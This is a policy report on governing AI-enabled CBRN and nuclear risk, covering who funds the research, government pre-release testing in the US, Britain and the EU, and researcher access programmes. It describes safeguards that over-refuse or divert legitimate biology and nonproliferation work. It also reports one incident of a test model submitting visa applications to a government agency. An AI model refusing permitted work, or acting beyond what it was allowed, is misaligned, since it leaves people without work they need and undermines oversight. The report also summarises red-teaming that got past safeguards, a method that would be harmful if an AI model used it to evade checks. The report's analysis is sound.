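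The Forum is also more reassuring. It writes that physical barriers and mature security systems "substantially mitigate" the risk, and contrasts nuclear security with biology and cybersecurity on this point. Lackner and Kara put more weight on how fast models change and warn that a fixed checklist of security measures will not keep up.

In one respect, VCDNP's report asks for something more definite from developers than the Forum, their own association, does, even though the report is the one that assigns most of the responsibility elsewhere. In it, Lackner and Kara say that developers should prevent their models from reconstructing sensitive, non-public information about facilities. The Forum mentions classifiers and the removal of some training data only as things that companies could do, and leaves open whether the AI industry or the nuclear industry is better placed to act.

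### A disproportionate share

Lackner and Kara conclude that developers and the nuclear security community must share responsibility, but that it will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear side. They argue that no developer could design safeguards against every way of attacking nuclear facilities, because the facilities differ greatly and keep their details secret. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and some developers may not add any. Facilities therefore need protection that works even when an attacker has an unrestricted model.

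The argument for better security at nuclear facilities is strong because a fence or a well-trained guard helps against every attacker, whether or not they have used a chatbot. Better facility security also fits how the field already works, since panellists in December stressed that nuclear security remains each state's responsibility.

One objection is that the conclusion suits the companies that paid for the talks. They earn money from the models, while plant operators and taxpayers would pay for most of the extra protection. In other industries, people often expect the company that creates a risk to pay for reducing it, even when someone else does the work. For example, a chemical plant may pay for its neighbours' warning sirens. Neither report proposes that AI companies help pay to protect nuclear facilities.

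The scope of the talks also made the organisers likely to conclude that the protection around nuclear material needed work, since they had asked how someone might get past it. A study of states trying to build weapons could have focused more on what models know.

The public would bear some of the burden too. Lackner and Kara suggest that governments may need to discuss how much information about nuclear facilities to keep releasing. People who live near a reactor use that information to judge its safety and to challenge decisions in court. If regulators publish less because chatbots have become good at reading these documents, residents will know less about the plant without the AI companies having given up anything.

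Lackner and Kara are probably right about who has to do most of the work, but their case is weaker on what developers owe in return. They acknowledge that nuclear experts can't prepare without knowing what the newest models can do, and only the developers know that before release. Yet they recommend informal contact, which a company can end at any time. It would be fairer to oblige developers to warn nuclear regulators about relevant new abilities before releasing a model, and perhaps to pay for some of the testing.

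### Who paid, and who wrote the report

VCDNP disclosed the Forum's funding in the report's acknowledgements, which describe the report as "independent research emerging from a workshop series funded by the Frontier Model Forum" and attribute the views to the two authors. But Kara's biography says he had worked on AI and nuclear security "in the AI industry", without naming his employer. At the panel on the day of publication, VCDNP introduced him as an AI safety manager at the Forum. According to his staff page at GovAI, the research organisation he later joined, he had led the Forum's work on nuclear security.

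So the person in charge of this subject at the organisation that paid for the talks also co-wrote the report that VCDNP called independent. Nothing suggests that the Forum changed the findings, and his knowledge of AI was a good reason to involve him. Lackner also brought long experience in the nuclear field. But a diplomat who read only the report would not have known of the connection, and one more line in the biography would have revealed it.

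The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes the Forum as a business association under American tax law, funded by its members, whose representatives make up its board. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least four of the six board members listed in the Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) work in policy or public affairs at their companies. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before.

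The Forum's policy against lobbying offers some protection but leaves plenty of room for influence. In the *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures. He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels between companies and government rather than create new ones. That may be good advice, but companies happy with voluntary arrangements would also like Congress to hear it.

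VCDNP has other sources of money. In March 2026 its director thanked the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the European Union and 13 national governments for contributions that had "sustained the Center's independence" (VCDNP 2026). Several of those governments, including those of the United States, Japan and Finland, have nuclear power plants to protect and little reason to want a report that gives AI companies too small a share of the work. Having many donors makes the centre less dependent on any one of them, but it does not make up for the Forum's role in this project.

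### Other money for research on AI and nuclear risks

A nuclear research centre that wants to avoid AI companies' money has few large donors to turn to. The MacArthur Foundation provided roughly half of the field's philanthropic funding before it left in 2023, according to *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*. The Carnegie Corporation, which also paid for Bajema's primer, calls itself the largest remaining philanthropic funder. In January 2026 it gave $8.2 million to twenty organisations for work on preventing nuclear war and escalation (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2026).

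Carnegie also leads a group of donors that includes Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. The group started with $10.2 million to give out over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Its first round drew nearly 500 applications. The donors identified promising proposals worth more than $68 million but awarded $5.4 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. They opened a second round in May 2026.

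Much of the funding for work on AI and nuclear weapons goes to a different problem, the use of AI in decisions about nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) lists the NNSA, the Defense Department, Anthropic, Carnegie and Open Philanthropy among the funders of such work, and argues that too much of it concerns machines launching missiles. Whether or not that criticism is fair, foundations and governments also influence which questions researchers ask.

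A donor can fund researchers through an intermediary. The AI Safety Fund, which helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, began this way in late 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies contributed the money, and the Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed it. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, an association that AI companies control, took over the fund. The Forum now manages the grants to people who study the dangers of AI, including $5.2 million that it awarded to 11 recipients in November 2025.

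Independence also depends on what the organisers do after the grant is made. They cannot register a main measure in advance, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory trial, because a series of private discussions has none. They could still publish the number of participants from each side, record disagreements and have a nuclear specialist with no connection to the Forum review the draft. These steps would cost very little and would not reveal who said what.

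### What the companies share with one another

The Frontier Model Forum now has a programme for nuclear and radiological risks, which draws on outside specialists. Domain experts review its material before publication because of possible information hazards, according to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. At the end of July 2026, the Forum's *Publications* included several items on biology and cybersecurity, but the January report was still the only one devoted to nuclear risks. Some nuclear work may be too sensitive to publish, or the companies may consider it less urgent.

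The companies also exchange information privately. In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement that covers serious risks to public safety, including CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards;
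- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
- dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help develop CBRN weapons.

Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve a classifier or design a better test. Without this rule, a company would hesitate to describe a new ability, because competitors could use the description to build a better product. The companies must also comply with competition law. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what they may share under competition law and export controls.

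In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of techniques for getting around safeguards. Members had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for biological and cyber risks (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). In May the Forum wrote in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither account gives the number of warnings exchanged or describes a nuclear case, so outsiders can't verify the improvements from them.

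Governments and weapons experts are not yet part of the agreement. The Forum plans to test sharing with other AI companies first and is exploring how to include governments. It worries that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report an incident. That concern is reasonable, but it also gives companies an argument against stricter reporting laws. Three of the members have begun exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

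Suppose a company notices that someone is using its model to collect information about the security of a particular nuclear plant. Under the agreement, the company could tell the other members about a dangerous ability or a weakness in its safeguards. Whether it could tell them about the user is less clear, because the definition of a threat covers attacks on AI models but does not mention attacks on power plants. The plant's operator, who most needs the warning, is not part of the agreement, so the company would have to warn them some other way.

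## Government testing and legal duties in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The companies in the Vienna talks could leave at any time. Governments can ask companies for more than talks, and the United States, Britain and the European Union have done so in different ways. American and British officials test models for weapons risk under voluntary agreements with the companies. The EU legally requires that risk to be assessed, but the companies do most of the assessment themselves.

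### Testing by agreement in the United States

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. By the end of the year the two institutes had published results from joint tests of one model from each company, including tests of both models in biology.

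NIST has expertise in measurement, but other agencies hold the classified information about weapons, so the national security memorandum that the White House (2024) issued that October divided the work among them. The institute would lead voluntary testing of commercial models. The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, would develop the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, using classified information where necessary. Several agencies would also plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. The memorandum turned the NNSA's experiment with testing Claude for nuclear risks into a standing task.

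A month later the institute set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The first members came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to work together on new tests and red teaming, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security among their subjects. Under this arrangement, a company does not have to negotiate with each agency separately, and testers can ask colleagues whether an alarming answer would be useful to an attacker.

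All the members are government bodies. A university or a nonproliferation centre can contribute only if one of them asks.

### A new name and more companies

After taking office in January 2025, President Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The testing continued, however, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

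The new name dropped the word "safety", but weapons remained among the center's subjects. Lutnick wanted CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He did not mention nuclear weapons in that list, but TRAINS continued under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

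That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated the older ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from across government can take part and send comments through TRAINS.

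If the count of 40 evaluations starts with the first agreements, CAISI completed about two a month. At that pace, most were probably automated tests or short sessions with experts, since an eight-week laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues reported would take too long.

The public cannot tell how many of the 40 tests covered CBRN risks or what they found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that the first agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every leading company. CAISI could keep the sensitive findings secret and still publish which kinds of weapons it tested for and whether the company changed anything afterwards.

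In June 2026 Trump rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum and replaced it with his own directive, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Classified weapons testing is therefore no longer based on Biden's memorandum, and CAISI's agreements with the companies matter more.

### A framework for testing hackers' tools

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a second route for testing. He gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models reach that level.

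Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model qualified, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for new models, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

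On August 3 a White House official said the administration had finalised the tests. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, describes them as cybersecurity tests that measure hacking ability. The official did not explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released the framework.

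The framework almost certainly covers only cyber risks. The order does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it does not list the Energy Department or the health agencies among the bodies that write the tests. The final text is secret, so officials could have added weapons tests without announcing it, but nothing they have said publicly suggests they did.

The cyber threshold may incidentally capture many of the models that pose biological risks, because a model that is very good at hacking will often be good at biology as well. CAISI can still test these models for weapons risks under its own agreements. But the threshold could miss a system built to design proteins, which could raise serious biological concerns without coming near the threshold for hacking.

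The process has also been less voluntary than its name suggests. In late June, before the framework existed, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did this at the administration's request and said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export law to take two Anthropic models off the market. Companies that saw this happen to a competitor will find it hard to refuse a voluntary test.

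The White House took up biological risks again on October 15, 2026, when Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting and asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk. The report is to cover three areas, including biosecurity and dual-use applications, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

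The same task force had told AI companies a week earlier that they must report security incidents involving their models and fix the causes. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force called this an obligation but specified no penalties in its statement. It acted because an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications to the State Department. It is unclear whether a company would also have to report a user who was trying to make a weapon.

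### Who checks the NSA?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside technical expert can catch a mistake. She also criticises the lack of public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, a status that brings early access to the most advanced models.

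The first of her two proposals is for the Defense Department to appoint some federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and contracts with the department. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they already do when buying cloud computing services, which outside assessors examine before officials authorise them.

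Second, she proposes that NIST consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

The first idea would make errors easier to catch, and an extra step is a small burden compared with a wrong designation. But the assessors would be checking the work of the NSA, which is part of their own sponsor, the Defense Department. They would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the government.

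Liu accepts the order's focus on hacking, but her scheme would be easy to extend to weapons because most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are research centres of the same legal type, and ten of them joined TRAINS at the start. A nonproliferation think tank would gain less because it has no secure computing centre and defends no power grid, so it would probably fail tests for both assessors and trusted partners.

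### Britain's chemical and biological testers

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The government said at the time of the renaming that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which gives it access to specialists in chemical and biological weapons.

The institute's chemistry and biology team writes questions with specialists, compares models with human experts, studies what novices can do with a model's help, and tries to get past safeguards against misuse. The institute depends on companies to grant access voluntarily, because no British law obliges developers to hand over their models. The leading companies have let it test their models before release.

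Britain's AI Security Institute has published more of its findings than its American counterpart. In May 2024 it reported that several models had answered more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctorates. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described a study in which novices with a model were nearly five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure as novices with only the internet. This fits the other studies, in which models help much more with written plans than with laboratory work.

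The same report included an encouraging result on safeguards. The institute's experts took about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Seven hours is still not long for a determined group, but far fewer people have the skill and patience for that than for a ten-minute attempt.

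The institute often leaves the names of the models out of such results. This helps it keep the companies' trust and makes the findings useful for tracking the technology as a whole, but customers and members of parliament cannot tell from the results which company has weak safeguards.

Much of the institute's influence is private. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that some had led to fixes. For the tests, OpenAI had given the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, and models that did not refuse requests. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is one of the clearer public examples of a government's weapons testing changing a product.

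### First access for the Americans

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

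By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations but not to the institute. This was the second time in a month that it had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Politico took this as a sign that Anthropic was going along with the request. The company declined to comment, though it had said publicly that it was working with the US government to expand access to international partners. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff did not have the model.

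The official also said that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy was fairly new. Under the 2024 agreements, the American institute had planned to work closely with the British one, and the two had tested unreleased models together.

A sensible argument supports the American position. A model that can break into government computers is dangerous no matter who uses it, and each additional copy or login gives thieves another chance to steal it. The country whose companies build the model also has the most to lose if its own networks are still unprotected.

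But the request covered whole models, so it also kept them from Britain's chemical and biological testers, whose work had nothing to do with the reason for it. The White House could have let these testers use a model through a monitored connection that blocked hacking tasks. American agencies would have benefited too, because a second team with different questions may notice what the first one missed.

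The administration changed its mind within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

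The reversal allowed Britain to have access to new models again but gave it no right to that access. Britain has what Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded government AI body, yet a request from another country's officials was enough to keep new models from it. A British law could require developers to submit their models before selling them in Britain, but a company could respond by releasing them there late or not at all.

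### What EU law requires

The EU passed a law first and is still building the relevant expertise. The AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The preamble lists lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using CBRN weapons among the risks.

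Anyone who knows how much computing power went into a model can apply that rule. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the EU's public criteria with the classified American benchmark. The public rule is fairer to developers, who can tell in advance whether it covers their models. It is also cruder, because computing power is only a rough guide to how much a model could help someone who wants a weapon, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. The European Commission can partly correct for this by designating models below the threshold.

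Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke unwanted behavior, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, including academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

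Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks for each such model. One is that the model could significantly lower the barriers to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack, or make one significantly worse. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Assessing nuclear and biological risks is therefore standard in Europe, whereas the American order of June 2026 left both out.

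A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and go ahead with a model only if the risk stays within that limit. It must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by about the time of release. Each company sets its own limit, much as Anthropic and OpenAI already did under their own policies, but a regulator can now ask why the company chose that limit and whether it kept to it.

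Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the law, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

### Outside evaluators and bought expertise

The code also requires independent outside evaluation, but two exceptions keep this from giving weapons experts a firm place in the process. A signatory may skip the evaluation if the new model is similar to, or no riskier than, one already shown to be safe. It may also do so if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and found none.

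The second exception could matter a lot for CBRN. There are few biosecurity evaluators and even fewer nuclear ones, since many of the people qualified to do nuclear evaluations hold security clearances that forbid them to discuss the subject with a company. A developer could search in good faith and find no one. The exception is understandable, because a rule that nobody can satisfy would only stop releases, but it removes the outside check where expertise is hardest to find.

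The AI Office faces the same shortage. The Commission has no weapons laboratory, France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. In 2025 the Office therefore sought outside help through a tender worth about €9 million, divided into six lots. One lot covered CBRN risks, including modelling how such harm might occur and building tests for it. The sum is modest for the whole range of systemic risks, but it pays for expertise that does not depend on the developers' goodwill.

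Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can formally alert the Commission to a model that worries them.

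By mid-October, there appeared to be no public case about a model's CBRN risk. So far, the main effect on weapons risk is probably on paperwork, because companies can now be fined for a thin assessment that in 2025 would only have drawn the AI Office's disapproval. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The law has a larger gap for the most capable models. It generally applies to models that companies offer in the EU, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. When the US government persuades companies to keep their strongest models in the United States temporarily, European regulators may have no authority over them during the months when outside scrutiny would be most useful.

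### After a bad result

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may test for CBRN risk | CAISI and the agencies in TRAINS, by agreement | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | The developer and evaluators it chooses; the Commission or its appointed experts, by law |
| Who sees the results | The agencies and the developer | The institute and the developer; the public gets general findings, often without model names | The developer and the AI Office; the public may get a summary |
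| What can follow | Voluntary changes, political pressure or an export order | Advice and voluntary changes | Required changes, restriction, withdrawal or a fine |
| Role for think tanks | None defined | Contracts and grants | Outside evaluator, contractor or, for individuals, member of the scientific panel |

A company might find, three weeks before release, that its new model gives novices far better help with dangerous biology than its last one did.

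In the United States, CAISI might already have the model and could ask biologists at a national laboratory which of its answers matter. It would then tell the company, which could improve its safeguards or go ahead without doing so. CAISI could not stop the company from going ahead. The Commerce Department perhaps could, with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, but such an order restricts only foreigners, so it is poorly suited to the risk of a virus. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including CBRN risks. Congress has passed no similar national law.

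The British institute could tell the company what it had found and advise ministers, but it would have to rely on the company being willing to fix the problem. So far companies have often fixed such problems, partly because they value the institute's help and partly because it would be awkward for them if something went wrong and the government had known about the danger.

The EU would act later but have stronger powers. If the company had signed the code, it would have promised not to release the model until the risk was acceptable by its own criteria. The AI Office might learn of the problem only when the report arrived, around the day of release. It could then question the assessment, appoint experts and order changes, but these steps take time, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

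American and British testers are thus better placed to discover a danger before release, while EU regulators are better placed to make a company act on it. Sharing test results would let EU regulators question companies about worrying findings, but companies give the testers access voluntarily and would be less willing to do so if each bad result could lead to an EU fine. A workable compromise might be to pass on only the most serious findings, and only after the company has had a set time to fix them.

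Think tanks have the most to gain from the European system, at least on paper. A group like SecureBio can serve as a company's outside evaluator or bid for the AI Office's contracts, and its staff can apply to join the scientific panel if they are independent of the developers. It may have to choose between these roles, because a group that evaluates a company's models should not also advise the regulator on them. Centres that study treaties and trade controls, such as CNS and VCDNP, are less suited to these roles, because the rules call for people who can test models. Nonproliferation researchers who want to gain that skill first need a model that will answer questions about weapons.

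## Access to models for legitimate weapons researchers

Safeguards against weapons questions also hinder people who work against weapons. Vaccine scientists grow dangerous viruses, treaty analysts study uranium enrichment, and independent testers have to ask for the help a model should refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic now relax some safeguards for some vetted users. But the programmes they describe publicly are for biology and cybersecurity, and none is meant for people who study the spread of nuclear or chemical weapons.

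### A summary of a public report

Suppose an analyst at a small think tank gives a chatbot a public IAEA report on a country's uranium enrichment. She asks for a one-page summary for a member of parliament, a table of changes in the stockpile over the past year, and a list of the places inspectors could not visit. The report contains all the information she needs, and the results would not help anyone enrich uranium.

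When a nonproliferation researcher asks a model to summarise a text about centrifuges and quantities of uranium, a classifier has to distinguish her request from a conversation about a secret weapons programme, which might contain the same terms. Depending on how the company uses the classifier, its system may block the answer, pass the request to a weaker model, or give her the summary and flag the conversation for review. A refusal might delay her work by an afternoon. A weaker model might misread a figure in a table, which could be worse.

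She then asks how much closer the larger stockpile brings the country to a bomb. Think tanks publish such estimates, and the member of parliament will want one. But the answer connects amounts of material to weapons, which is closer to what the safeguard is meant to block, so the company has to decide at what point in an ordinary conversation the safeguard should apply.

Stewart noted such refusals in 2024, when he proposed exempting some researchers. Newer models may well do better, but nobody appears to have published figures on how often they refuse nuclear analysts' requests.

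### Evidence from biology and security work

There is more evidence on biology, but most of it comes from one company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable Claude model. AI researchers quickly objected, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

Anthropic had expected the filter to frustrate legitimate users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It also reports that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift". In 2025, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4.

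The company gives two examples of why the filter is hard to narrow. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

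Most of the benefit went to people asking about their health or studying biology. The filter still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research". The 85% figure is therefore a poor measure of access for the experts who most need the model. Anthropic hasn't published how many of the remaining diversions are mistakes.

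Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* includes test scores that give a rough idea of how much safeguards reduce performance in other work. On a programming test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. Fable's filters send some security tasks to a weaker model, which probably explains much of the difference. But readers can't tell from the scores which of those tasks the filters should have redirected.

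With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Part of the drop came from allowing users to look for software flaws, which Anthropic had previously blocked. That change may have been right, but it is different from building a filter that makes fewer errors under the same rule.

OpenAI publishes less about the problem. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers but gives no figures.

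### What vetted biologists get

That OpenAI programme is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. The models give these institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block anything associated with making a weapon. OpenAI monitors the accounts for abuse.

OpenAI runs a second programme, which takes applications through a public form titled *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. An organisation must prove who it is and show that the research fits its mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health, supervised teaching and biosecurity.

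On the form, the organisation confirms that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. If someone breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim, the organisation covers OpenAI's costs. A large university already has most of these arrangements, along with lawyers and insurance, but a think tank with five employees probably doesn't.

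OpenAI keeps its strongest biology model, GPT-Rosalind, separate. The company introduced it in April 2026, according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, and a month later began offering it free to some developers of biological defences. Qualified applicants from any country may apply. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which helps laboratories and companies catch dangerous DNA orders, as one of the first users. OpenAI also opened the model to selected US government and allied partners, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which supports vaccine development.

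According to its application form, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* gives priority to applicants with a clear plan for sharing their results. This makes sense for someone building a tool that tracks outbreaks, but it is awkward for someone who studies how people might misuse biology, because their most important result may be dangerous to share.

Anthropic began more informally. In 2025 it exempted some users from its classifiers after staff checked whether their organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure. By August 2026 it was enrolling the first participants in a life sciences programme that it had set up with the US government.

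Members of the Life Sciences Verification Program can use Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, but its other safeguards stay on. At first, only US organisations could join. The next version, Mythos 5.2, is also available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Vetted users may have to let a company keep their data. Anthropic's similar programme for cybersecurity requires members to let the company retain their data to look for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption. Such a rule protects the public, but it could deter a researcher whose notes name confidential sources.

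### Who falls outside the programmes

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* lists only cybersecurity and life sciences, and OpenAI's public form requires a biology research purpose. A doctor developing a treatment for nerve agent poisoning might qualify, but an analyst who compares countries' chemical declarations or reads enrichment reports almost certainly would not. Either company may make private exceptions, but researchers cannot plan projects around exceptions they don't know about.

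Biology may have come first partly because the companies consider it the greatest danger and partly because it has far more customers. Drug companies and universities will pay for a model that speeds up research, whereas there are few nonproliferation centres and most depend on grants.

Government users have another route to access, because Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allows contracts that adjust the rules for them, for example to permit foreign intelligence analysis. The ban on designing or using weapons still applies. An intelligence officer could therefore have written permission to analyse a public report on a country's enrichment programme, while a think tank analyst working from the same report could use the model only if the filter didn't block her.

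None of these arrangements suits international inspectors well. The IAEA and the OPCW employ people from many countries, so a rule based on nationality could split an inspection team. Inspectors also handle confidential information from the states they inspect, which they could not simply paste into a company's chatbot.

Testers who work with a company usually get the fullest access, sometimes to models that do not refuse requests. Anthropic has worked with British and American government testers and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But this access depends on an invitation or an agreement, and a company has little reason to invite researchers who suspect that its own tests missed something.

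### Testing without permission

A researcher can also test the public version of a model without asking anyone, but she risks losing her account. Before November 2026, Anthropic's rules banned using its products to produce, design or illegally acquire weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. That wording did not ban reading or writing about weapons, so a filter that stopped the analyst's summary would have blocked a permitted use. A tester who tries to get weapons advice out of Claude is in a weaker position, because her questions look just like a violation.

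Anthropic says in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that the new version of the policy, which took effect on November 12, draws on misuse the company observed in the past year, including in weapons development. The *Usage Policy* (2026) allows Anthropic to warn users, or to limit, suspend or end their access, even if it only suspects a violation.

The policy allows security researchers to test computer systems that they own or that the owner has authorised them to test, and they can apply to Anthropic for looser cyber safeguards. A researcher can therefore ask a bank for permission to test its website, but to check whether Claude would help a novice with a pathogen, she has to ask Anthropic, whose product she may end up criticising.

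Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They argued that companies' terms discourage honest safety research, because researchers fear a ban or a lawsuit. They asked developers for two promises:

- A legal safe harbor, meaning that the company will not sue people who test its models in good faith and disclose what they find responsibly.
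- A technical safe harbor, meaning that the company will not suspend those people's accounts. Universities or another independent body could vouch for researchers, or suspended users could appeal to someone outside the company.

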